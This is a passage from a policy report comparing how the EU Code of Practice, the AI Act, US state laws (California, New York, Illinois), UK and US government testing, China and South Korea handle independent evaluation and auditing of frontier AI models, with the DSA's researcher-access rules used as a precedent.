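The Code may be more useful as a defence. If a developer sued an evaluator for testing a model's safeguards, the evaluator could argue that the developer had publicly promised not to sue. Many European courts are reluctant to let a party go back on assurances that others have relied on.

**Consumer law.** The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices treats some breaches of a code of conduct as misleading. The company must have indicated in its marketing that the code binds it, the commitment must be firm and verifiable, and the breach must be likely to affect a consumer's decision to buy. It is easy to verify whether a developer has published selection criteria, but hard to verify whether it allowed "adequate" time. The main difficulty is showing that an average consumer chose a chatbot because outsiders could test it.

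An evaluator isn't a consumer, so a consumer organisation or a public authority would normally have to bring the case. The likely result is an order to stop the misleading claim. A developer could comply by no longer advertising its signature, and the evaluator would still have no access.

EU competition law can force a dominant company to deal with another business, but the traditional test is strict: the access must be indispensable, and the refusal must threaten to eliminate competition in a related market. A developer that turns away one evaluator and hires another is unlikely to threaten competition to that degree. An evaluator would have a stronger case if several developers agreed not to hire it because its reports were too harsh. The agreement itself could be unlawful, even if none of the developers was dominant.

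**Complaints to the AI Office.** Under the AI Act, "downstream providers" (companies that build someone else's model into their own AI system) have a specific right to complain to the AI Office. Ordinary evaluators aren't downstream providers, so they don't have this right. They can still write to the AI Office, which can question the developer in response, or they can give the Act's scientific panel evidence of a serious risk. They probably can't make either body act.

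People who work for an evaluator have somewhat better protection. The EU's whistleblower directive covers people, including contractors, who learn of a breach through their work, and the AI Act extends it to breaches of the Act. They can generally report such a breach to the authorities despite a confidentiality agreement if they reasonably believe the report is necessary to reveal it. However, a team that never got access has little to report, and a breach of the Code alone may not be covered.

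These routes could lead to compensation, a corrected advertisement or an investigation, but none reliably gives evaluators access to a model, especially before its release.

### The case that the Code works like law

Evaluators may not need a legal right of access if developers have strong enough reasons to let them in. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that the Code turns the Act's general requirements into concrete standards and gives developers a powerful incentive to follow safer practices. *EU AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, calls the Code voluntary but also says it imposes "extensive obligations". The compliance department of a company that has signed the Code probably sees it the same way.

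Signing the Code also reduces what a developer has to prove in practice, because a company that doesn't sign must justify its own methods. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists independent evaluations as one way to do this, so a company that refuses to sign in order to avoid outside evaluators may end up hiring them anyway.

The Code can also affect companies that never signed it, because the Act requires evaluations to reflect the state of the art. CSET called the safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test their models. If most leading developers used outside evaluators, and those evaluators found dangers that internal teams miss, outside evaluation would be close to a legal requirement even for non-signatories such as Meta, without any change to the Act.

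That process would take years, and it would still create a duty for the developer rather than a right for any evaluator.

### The case that it doesn't

A signatory can withdraw from the Code, or avoid the commitments by not signing again after the next revision, whereas a developer can escape a statute only by leaving the market. All seven signatories at or near the frontier were still on the list in September 2026, and any that withdrew would immediately have to defend its testing by other means. But that would be easiest for a large company with a good legal team, which is the kind of company the safety chapter mostly covers.

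Vague terms also favour the developer, because it can decide that six days is "adequate", release the model and explain the decision later. An evaluator with a legal right of access could challenge that decision before the release.

The gap between the Code and the Act weakens the fines too. Suppose proper outside evaluation of a model costs a developer €2 million, including its engineers' time. If the developer gives evaluators almost nothing instead, assume that the AI Office investigates with a probability of 10 per cent, finds a breach of the Act in 20 per cent of those investigations, and then imposes a fine of €60 million. (All these figures are invented.) The expected fine is

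$$0.10 \times 0.20 \times 60 = 1.2 \text{ million euros,}$$

which is less than the developer saved. If breaking the Code were enough for a fine, so that every investigation ended in one, the expected fine would be €6 million and the proper evaluation would be the cheaper choice. The calculation leaves out lawyers, bad publicity and the chance that the model hurts someone, all of which push the developer towards testing. Still, it shows why a large maximum fine can have a weak effect on one particular commitment. Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, made a related point a week after the Code appeared: its success will depend on the political will and the institutional capacity to enforce it.

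Letting developers choose their own evaluators is a serious weakness, but a statute wouldn't automatically remove it. Under the Digital Services Act, very large online platforms choose and pay the outside auditors who examine them each year. A law would fix this only if it let someone other than the developer assign the evaluator.

Developers may also gain more influence over what counts as good practice. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic want rapidly changing industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, to play a larger role. They argue this could address cybersecurity risks and avoid a race to the bottom. This approach could work well for technical methods, which developers know best, but it is a poor way to decide how much access outsiders need, because the companies writing the standard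 would have to grant that access.

### What happened with online platforms

The EU has already tried both voluntary commitments and a legal right of access with social media companies and search engines. Researchers wanted these companies' data to study how false information spreads.

The voluntary approach came first. In the 2018 Code of Practice on Disinformation, companies including Facebook, Google and Twitter promised to support independent research, but two years later the Commission found that researchers' access to data was still episodic and arbitrary. The signatories of a stronger version in June 2022 committed to provide automated access to public data and to help set up an independent body to vet researchers who wanted more sensitive data.

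In early 2023 Twitter ended free access to its API, which cut off many academic projects, and that May it left the code. Meta stayed, but in August 2024 it closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists had used to follow what was spreading on Facebook and Instagram. It offered a replacement, the Meta Content Library, to a narrower group of users. In January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would not follow the code's commitments on fact-checking. The code did produce regular public reports, and some platforms opened research programmes while it was in force. But the DSA was already on its way by then and may have been part of the reason.

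Article 40 of the DSA then made access a legal duty for platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, with separate rules for public and internal data.

| | Public data | Internal data |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | Researchers independent of commercial interests, including at non-profits | Vetted researchers at research organisations |
| Object | Data that anyone can see on the platform | Data needed to study systemic risks in the EU |
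| Who checks the researcher | The platform, at first | A national regulator |
| Grounds for the platform to object | The researcher doesn't meet the conditions | It lacks the data, or access would seriously endanger security or confidential information |
| Possible penalty | Up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover | The same |

The rules on internal data are much closer to a full statutory right than Measure 3.5 is. Researchers apply to the regulator, and the platform does not choose them. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes to the regulator's request. If it does, it must propose another way to provide suitable data, and the regulator decides.

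The DSA became law in autumn 2022, but researchers could not apply for internal data until 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. The regulator then has up to 80 working days, or about four months, to decide on an application. Developers often release models less than four months apart, so an evaluator using the same procedure could easily get permission to test a model that was no longer the newest.

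The Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million on 5 December 2025, the first fine under the DSA. It covered three breaches, which concerned the blue checkmark, the advertising archive and researchers' access to public data. On researchers' access, the Commission found that X's terms of service prohibited eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, for instance by scraping, and that its application process put unnecessary barriers in their way. X challenged the decision before the EU's General Court in February 2026.

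The case took almost two years from the opening of proceedings to the fine, but it shows that a legal duty still applies after a company leaves a voluntary code. X was fined even though it had left the disinformation code in 2023. X belongs to xAI, which signed the safety chapter of the AI Code. If xAI withdrew from that chapter, no EU law would oblige it to admit independent evaluators, although the Commission could still inspect its models.

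National courts can be much faster. In February 2025, the non-profit Democracy Reporting International asked a Berlin court for access to public data from X before Germany's federal election. Within days, the court ordered X to provide it. X contested the order, and the case ended without a final ruling on whether the group was entitled to the data. A year later, a Berlin appeal court ordered X to give the same group access to data about Hungary's coming election. An evaluator could not bring a similar case under the AI Code because it would have no legal provision to invoke.

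A legal right does not guarantee good access either. In October 2025, the Commission provisionally found that Meta and TikTok made it too burdensome for researchers to request public data and often left them with partial or unreliable data. Like X, both companies handled these applications themselves. Measure 3.5 also leaves applications to the company, which suggests that a law with the same wording would have the same problems.

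The comparison has limits because a platform can give the same public data to 500 researchers at little extra cost, while a developer must provide secure access and engineers for each team testing an unreleased model. A general right for every qualified evaluator would therefore be unworkable before release. A regulator could instead choose one or two teams for each risk and require the developer to give them access. After release, when more teams can use the same interface, the DSA's system for internal data would work quite well.

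### Proposals for stronger powers

Governments asked for stricter rules in autumn 2026, but the best-known proposal is less firm than it sounds. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), published on 21 September, was signed by leaders and ministers from 20 countries and by the Commission's president. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the count rose to 21 countries the next day and that the US, China and the UK had not signed.

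The statement calls for companies to include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation, with qualified evaluators granted sufficient access" in their own safety protocols. It doesn't specify who would make the testing mandatory, and a rule that a company imposes on itself is no more binding than the Code. "Sufficient" access is about as vague as "adequate" access. The call for an international institution that could "enable verification" goes further, but the signatories agreed only to explore it.

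Even if the leaders meant legislation, they would need more support in the EU. Eight of the 27 member states were on the first list: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain. An amendment to the AI Act normally needs the support of at least 15 member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population, and a majority in the European Parliament. The Commission's signature helps because the Commission proposes EU laws.

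In November, frontier developers made a softer promise in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). They committed to "support the evaluation of models by qualified independent evaluators", but only where this is appropriate, proportionate to the risk and consistent with existing arrangements. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed, but the promise adds almost nothing for them because they had already accepted the Code's more detailed commitments. Google, Amazon, xAI and Meta are not listed as signatories. The declaration also commits signatories to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent third-party evaluation. This commitment could matter more if those standards require access for evaluators.

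Hungary has proposed something much closer to a power of inspection. In October, it published an informal discussion paper suggesting a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts. Bede (2026) reports in *Tanács Zoltán* that the team could join developers' work during development and testing, assess the risks, and slow or stop the development of models it considers dangerous. Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's science and technology minister, said on 1 December that companies' voluntary commitments are not enough and that governments need to take over such initiatives. He noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just made similar proposals, including the use of independent outside experts.

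The Hungarian plan would address several weaknesses of the Code. Developers could not choose or refuse the team, and the team would arrive early enough to influence the model. But most leading developers train their models in the United States, where EU officials have no power to enter an office or stop a training run. So the EU would have to make access a condition of selling in Europe, and a developer could respond by releasing its models there later or not at all.

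The EU's team would also need many staff. METR has six people inside Anthropic, and placing six at each of the seven leading signatories and Meta would take 48 people, roughly the size of the AI Office's whole safety unit. The plan would give independent evaluators no right of their own, since the access would belong to the EU's team.

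## How do other frontier AI regimes treat outside evaluation?

Like the Code, the laws of California, New York, Illinois, China and South Korea give independent evaluators no right to test frontier models. The Code calls for more outside testing of models than any of these laws. Illinois will require more outside checking of companies than the Code does, because large developers there must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. California and New York only require developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators. The British and US governments test models by agreement with the companies.

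| | EU Code | California and New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is outside evaluation required? | Yes for signatories, with exemptions | No, only disclosure | An audit is; for evaluation, only disclosure |
| When | Before release, with access afterwards | Disclosure by the day of release | Audit every year from 2028 |
| Who chooses the outsider | The developer | The developer | The developer |
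| Access | "Adequate", with a list of examples | Not specified | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit |
| Protection for the outsider | No retaliation after release | None | None against the developer |
| Who sees the results | The AI Office; the public sees a summary at most | The public, in summary | The public and the state, with redactions |
| Maximum penalty | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, for breaching the AI Act | $1 million; in New York $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

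The other arrangements are voluntary or leave the testing to developers and the state.

| | Seoul commitments | UK and US testing agreements | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is outside evaluation required? | No, companies consider it "as appropriate" | No, companies agree to it | The regulator tests; an outside assessor is optional | No |
| When | Throughout development and use | Before and after release | Before a public launch | The developer assesses risk throughout |
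| Who chooses the outsider | The developer | The government agency is the tester | The developer, for an optional assessor | The developer, if it wants one |
| Access | Not specified | By agreement, often with weaker safeguards in the US | Whatever the regulator needs for an inspection | Documents, if the ministry investigates |
| Protection for the outsider | None | None published | None | None |
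| Who sees the results | The public, with exceptions | The government and the developer, sometimes the public | The regulator | The ministry |
| Maximum penalty | None | None | Suspension of the service | 30 million won, for ignoring an order |

### Evaluating a model and auditing a company

An evaluator tests what a model can do or tends to do, while an auditor checks whether a company has followed a set of rules, usually its own safety framework in the case of frontier AI.

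Suppose a company's framework commits it to testing every new model on 400 questions about dangerous biology and adding stronger safeguards if the model scores above 70 per cent. An evaluator would ask the model those questions, or better ones, and try to get past its refusals. An auditor, who might never prompt the model, would check that the company tested the version it released, recorded the score correctly and added the safeguards if the score required them.

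A company can therefore pass an audit with a dangerous model because its test was too easy or its threshold too high, or fail one with a harmless model because somebody skipped a step. Evaluators, by contrast, can miss procedural failures. A team that tests one model for four weeks may never learn that the company ignored its own threshold for the previous three releases.

Neither necessarily involves assessing whether the framework is any good. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come closest, since METR judged the company's reasoning rather than only checking that it had followed its procedures.

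The Code calls for outside evaluation but not an outside audit. Illinois requires an audit but leaves outside evaluation up to the developer. California and New York require neither.

### The Seoul commitments and what became of them

In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to explain "how, if at all" they involved outsiders in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of their safety frameworks and their adherence to those frameworks. A company could therefore meet this commitment by stating that it involved no outsiders.

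Four more companies joined later. The signatories included the Chinese developer Zhipu and the South Korean companies Samsung and Naver, none of which signed the Code. Meta also signed, a year before it refused to sign the Code.

The main promise was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. By March 2025, METR counted 12 companies with a published framework, including xAI, whose framework was still a draft, and nobody could penalise the companies that had not published one.

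The Seoul commitments mattered more as a template. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of California's frontier AI law, includes the legislature's finding that the major developers had already made frontier AI frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The law made these frameworks compulsory, and the topics they must cover, such as risk thresholds, safeguards and the use of third parties, closely resemble the Seoul list.

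### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Most of it concerns "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained or started to train a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations and whose annual revenue, including affiliates, is above $500 million. The compute threshold is ten times the EU's. Meta's Llama 3.1 falls between the two thresholds, so it isn't a frontier model under SB 53.

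The law requires a developer's framework to describe its approach to "using third parties" to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. When the developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

The law doesn't define "extent", so a developer might comply with one sentence that names an evaluator or says there was none. The law also sets no minimum for time or access and no test of independence, so a consultancy that gets most of its income from the developer could count as a third party.

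California requires developers to disclose publicly whether outsiders took part in testing a model, whereas a signatory's public summary under the Code can omit this. A European who wants to know whether outsiders tested a new model may therefore learn more from the report the developer publishes for California.

SB 53 also makes the developer's own promises enforceable. A large developer that fails to comply with its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer promises in its framework that an independent team will test every new model for biological risk, then skips the test, California's attorney general can sue. Under the EU system, breaking the same promise leads to a fine only if the Commission can also show a breach of the AI Act.

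New York copied most of California's rules. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' required frameworks and transparency reports as identical, though the laws' wording differs slightly. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which applies from 1 January 2027, requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" third-party assessment. California's law omits "in detail" and uses "approaches" instead of "handles". A company that wrote two vague lines about outside evaluators would therefore find it harder to show compliance in New York.

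New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services that can make rules under the act and consider additional reporting or publication requirements. The office could plausibly require developers to state how many days an evaluator had and which version of the model it tested. It probably couldn't require the evaluation itself, since its power to add requirements covers reporting and publication.

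The California and New York legislatures both considered requiring third-party audits. An analysis for the California State Assembly in July 2025 describes a version of SB 53 with annual audits starting in 2030, a date chosen to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law does not require audits. In New York, earlier drafts of the RAISE Act included third-party audits, but the final version dropped them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

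Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without robust third-party verification, the state risks enforcing the law only in fairly egregious cases. This seems right about published documents. An attorney general who reads a transparency report can't tell whether the tests behind it were sound, and METR found that even an honest public report can give too favourable an impression of a company's monitoring. But the state has other sources of information. Developers must report serious incidents, and the law protects employees responsible for safety who report violations. It doesn't protect outside evaluators, because they aren't employees.

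### The yearly audit in Illinois

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that the three states use the same core template. Another law firm, Cooley (2026), singles out the audit as what sets Illinois apart. Illinois enacted its law, SB 315, in July 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that this leaves about a year and a half to build auditing expertise.

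Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks a developer's compliance with the section on frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements. In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail.

The auditor "shall be granted access" to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. A developer that withholds these materials from its auditor hasn't had the audit the law requires, so the attorney general can seek a penalty without proving anything about the state of the art in testing. This is closer to a legal right of access than anything in the Code, but only the auditor the developer picked has this right, and that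 auditor can't sue to enforce it because the act creates no private right of action.

The act is less clear about access to the model. "Materials" most naturally means documents and data, but the section under audit also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. To check a company's written claim that its model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons, an auditor could reasonably want to see the test transcripts, and perhaps to have some of the tests repeated. A cautious auditor would specify this access in the contract.

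The developer can impose strict security conditions, such as review on its premises and limits on taking notes or copying. These protect secrets well, but an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to write a detailed report.

The act requires independence by prohibiting auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and by prohibiting any payment that depends on the results. It is stricter about investments than the Code's definition. If Anthropic still owns its stake in Goodfire, Goodfire couldn't audit Anthropic. The act is looser about fees. An auditor that earned 80 per cent of its income from one developer would apparently still qualify in Illinois, but would hardly count as financially independent under the Code.

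Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy. The published report has to list the people involved, their conflicts of interest and the method, though the developer can redact whatever is necessary to protect secrets or security. The Code doesn't require developers to publish any of this information about their evaluators.

State officials see little more than the public does. DLA Piper (2026) observes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report, although the company must keep a copy while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward. The act exempts unredacted audit reports that officials hold from freedom-of-information requests, so the legislature seems to have expected officials to obtain one sometimes, for instance during a lawsuit. The AI Office sees much more, because it receives the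 Model Report with only national security redactions.

Each audit covers a company rather than a single model, so demand for auditors should be modest. Ten developers would need ten audits a year, compared with the 80 evaluations they might need under the Code.

The penalty may be too low to matter by itself. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion earns $1 million in about 26 minutes. If a proper audit cost $2 million (an invented figure), skipping the first one would be cheaper even with the maximum fine of $1 million. The maximum then rises to $3 million, which is more than a second audit would cost. The embarrassment of being the only large developer without an audit report is probably a stronger incentive.

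### Testing by the British and US governments

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, has agreements with five of the Code's signatories. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google Microsoft and xAI* reports that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024 and that CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026.

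NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements also support testing in classified settings, which makes CAISI better placed than almost any private evaluator to test for nuclear risk.

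The UK government set up its AI Security Institute in 2023 without legal power to demand access to models, so the institute also depends on companies' consent. It works with several leading developers under non-binding memorandums. A company can leave such an arrangement more easily than it can leave the Code, because a company that leaves the Code must still meet its obligations under the AI Act.

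The public learns little from most of these tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency. But in late 2024 the British and American institutes published joint reports on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1, and disclosed that testers had routinely bypassed the safeguards they tested on the Claude model.

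The US arrangement became more formal in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, which asks developers of the most capable models to give the government up to 30 days with a new model before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. A classified test of cyber capabilities determines which models the order covers. The Congressional Research Service describes the review as voluntary and warns that it will have gaps if major developers decline to take part or the window is too short to identify risks.

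In practice, developers probably cannot decline the review. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that it is voluntary in name only. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and released it broadly only after the administration agreed. The think tank is a political opponent of the administration, and OpenAI did formally consent, but OpenAI had a strong reason to agree after seeing a competitor's models removed from public access.

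The US government can therefore delay a release, which no evaluator under the Code can do, but outsiders can't judge how it uses that influence. The administration finalised its testing framework in August and hadn't published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The framework was still secret a month later, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, the UK's institute and the AI Office might have to wait until the US government has finished testing.

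### China and South Korea

China comes closest to requiring outside testing before release, but the state does the testing and mainly examines content. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a company whose public service could shape opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The company can do the assessment itself or hire an outside organisation. In practice, the internet regulator's officials also test the model with questions before they approve the filing.

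A technical standard from February 2024 calls for assessment using a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Assessors check a sample of 1,000 answers by hand, and at least 90 per cent must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of questions that it should refuse. Unacceptable content includes threats to state power, discrimination and violations of privacy.

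A refusal counts as a success in that second test, so a model could get a perfect score even if it contains detailed information about pathogens that it refuses to give. Chinese approval is therefore weak evidence about the risks the Code mainly covers.

Inspectors can require companies to explain their training data and algorithms and to provide technical support, so the state's access can be deep. These powers give independent researchers no access. A company that refuses to correct a violation may have to suspend its service.

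South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. It requires developers of AI systems trained with at least $10^{26}$ operations to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, to set up a way to monitor and handle safety incidents, and to send the results to the science ministry. The law encourages independent verification and certification but doesn't require either for frontier models. The ministry can investigate a suspected violation and order the company to correct it. A company that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), but the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose any fines.

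### The same model in the EU, California and Illinois

Suppose a company with annual revenue of $20 billion has signed the Code and releases its most capable model so far on 1 March 2028. Training took $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations, so all three regimes apply. (The example assumes that the Code's terms stay the same and that Congress doesn't override the state laws.)

In its published framework, the company promises outside tests for biological and cyberattack risks before every major release. An outside biology team gets four weeks and a helpful-only version of the model, and finds that the model could seriously help someone make a pathogen. The company strengthens its safeguards. It starts looking for a cybersecurity team too late to find one, and releases the model without the outside cyberattack test.

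| Date in 2028 | EU | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| January and February | The biology team tests the model in confidence | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 March | The AI Office gets the Model Report, or an interim version | The public gets a transparency report | The same report, with machine-readable summaries |
| By 22 March | The AI Office has the full report, if it first received an interim one | Nothing new | Nothing new |
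| From March | Selected evaluators can use the released and helpful-only versions | Nothing | Nothing |
| Every three months | Nothing | A state office gets a confidential summary of risks from internal use | The same, for a state agency |
| By 1 November | Nothing | Nothing | The public gets the redacted audit report, if the auditor delivers it on 2 October |

The AI Office learns the most about the model, because the Model Report covers the biology team's access and, if confidentiality terms allow, its findings. The company may not have to explain its failed search for a cybersecurity team, since an outside team took part.

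In California, anyone can read in the company's report on the day of release that outsiders took part in testing, and a careful reader may notice that the report mentions only biology. The report summarizes the finding about pathogens if the company treats the outside test as part of its own risk assessment. Otherwise, the public may learn only that a test took place.

Illinois has the slowest process, but its auditor learns the most about the company. In this case, the auditor reads the unredacted framework, which promises a cyberattack test, and finds no such test in the records. The auditor should report this as a material deviation. The public can read about it eight months after the release, unless the company can justify a redaction.

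Authorities elsewhere could then use the Illinois report. California also penalises a company that breaks its own framework, so its attorney general could use the published finding to open a case. The AI Office could cite it in a request for information. Both could act before the audit, but without it they might not know what to ask for.

### Could one evaluation serve several regimes?

One good outside evaluation can be used under all four regimes. The biology team's work would count towards Appendix 3.5, supply the entry on third-party evaluators in the transparency reports, and give the Illinois auditor evidence that the company followed that part of its framework. Giving the team early access to the model wouldn't trigger the transparency report, because the state laws don't treat sharing a model for evaluation as deployment.

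A single test for both the EU and the US states works best if the company designs it for the EU, whose list of risks is wider. The state laws cover only catastrophic risks, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. They don't list harmful manipulation. Their definition covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, while the Code also covers models that help human hackers. A test made only for California could leave out whether a model gives hackers that help.

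A government test is harder to reuse under the Code. CAISI doesn't depend on any developer for money or management, so it could probably count as an independent external evaluator, and its 30-day window is about as long as the 20 business days the Code gives as an example. But if the results are classified, the AI Office may receive no report and would have to rely on the developer's account of what CAISI found.

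The audit requires work separate from the biology team's test. The team might be able to do the audit too, since the Illinois act doesn't forbid it, but it would then be checking a process that included its own test. A second fee from the same developer would also make the team more dependent on that developer.

No regulator has agreed to accept paperwork prepared for a regulator across the Atlantic. Illinois can treat compliance with an equivalent federal law or guidance document as compliance with its act, provided the federal rules include independent audits. California and New York have similar clauses for incident reporting. None of these clauses mentions foreign rules, so a company can't send Illinois its EU Model Report in place of an audit. The federal government may adopt an equivalent. DLA Piper cites a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, as a sign that independent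 audits are under consideration outside Illinois.

Companies have converged faster than regulators. OpenAI uses one published framework for California and the EU, and treats the EU's Model Report and California's transparency report as the same kind of document. Its definition of systemic risk combines California's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion with the EU's category of harmful manipulation. This convergence in how a company describes its risk management saves work.

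The two systems remain separate. OpenAI's US company is responsible for complying with Californian law, and its Irish company with the Code. The promise to update a Model Report when the case for accepting a risk weakens applies only to models under the AI Act.

On outside evaluation, the shared document meets the lower of the two standards. OpenAI's "may" makes no commitment, but it is probably enough for California, which requires only a description of the company's approach. The Californian penalty may even discourage firmer wording, because a company that copied Appendix 3.5 into its framework would turn a voluntary EU commitment into a promise that California's attorney general could enforce.
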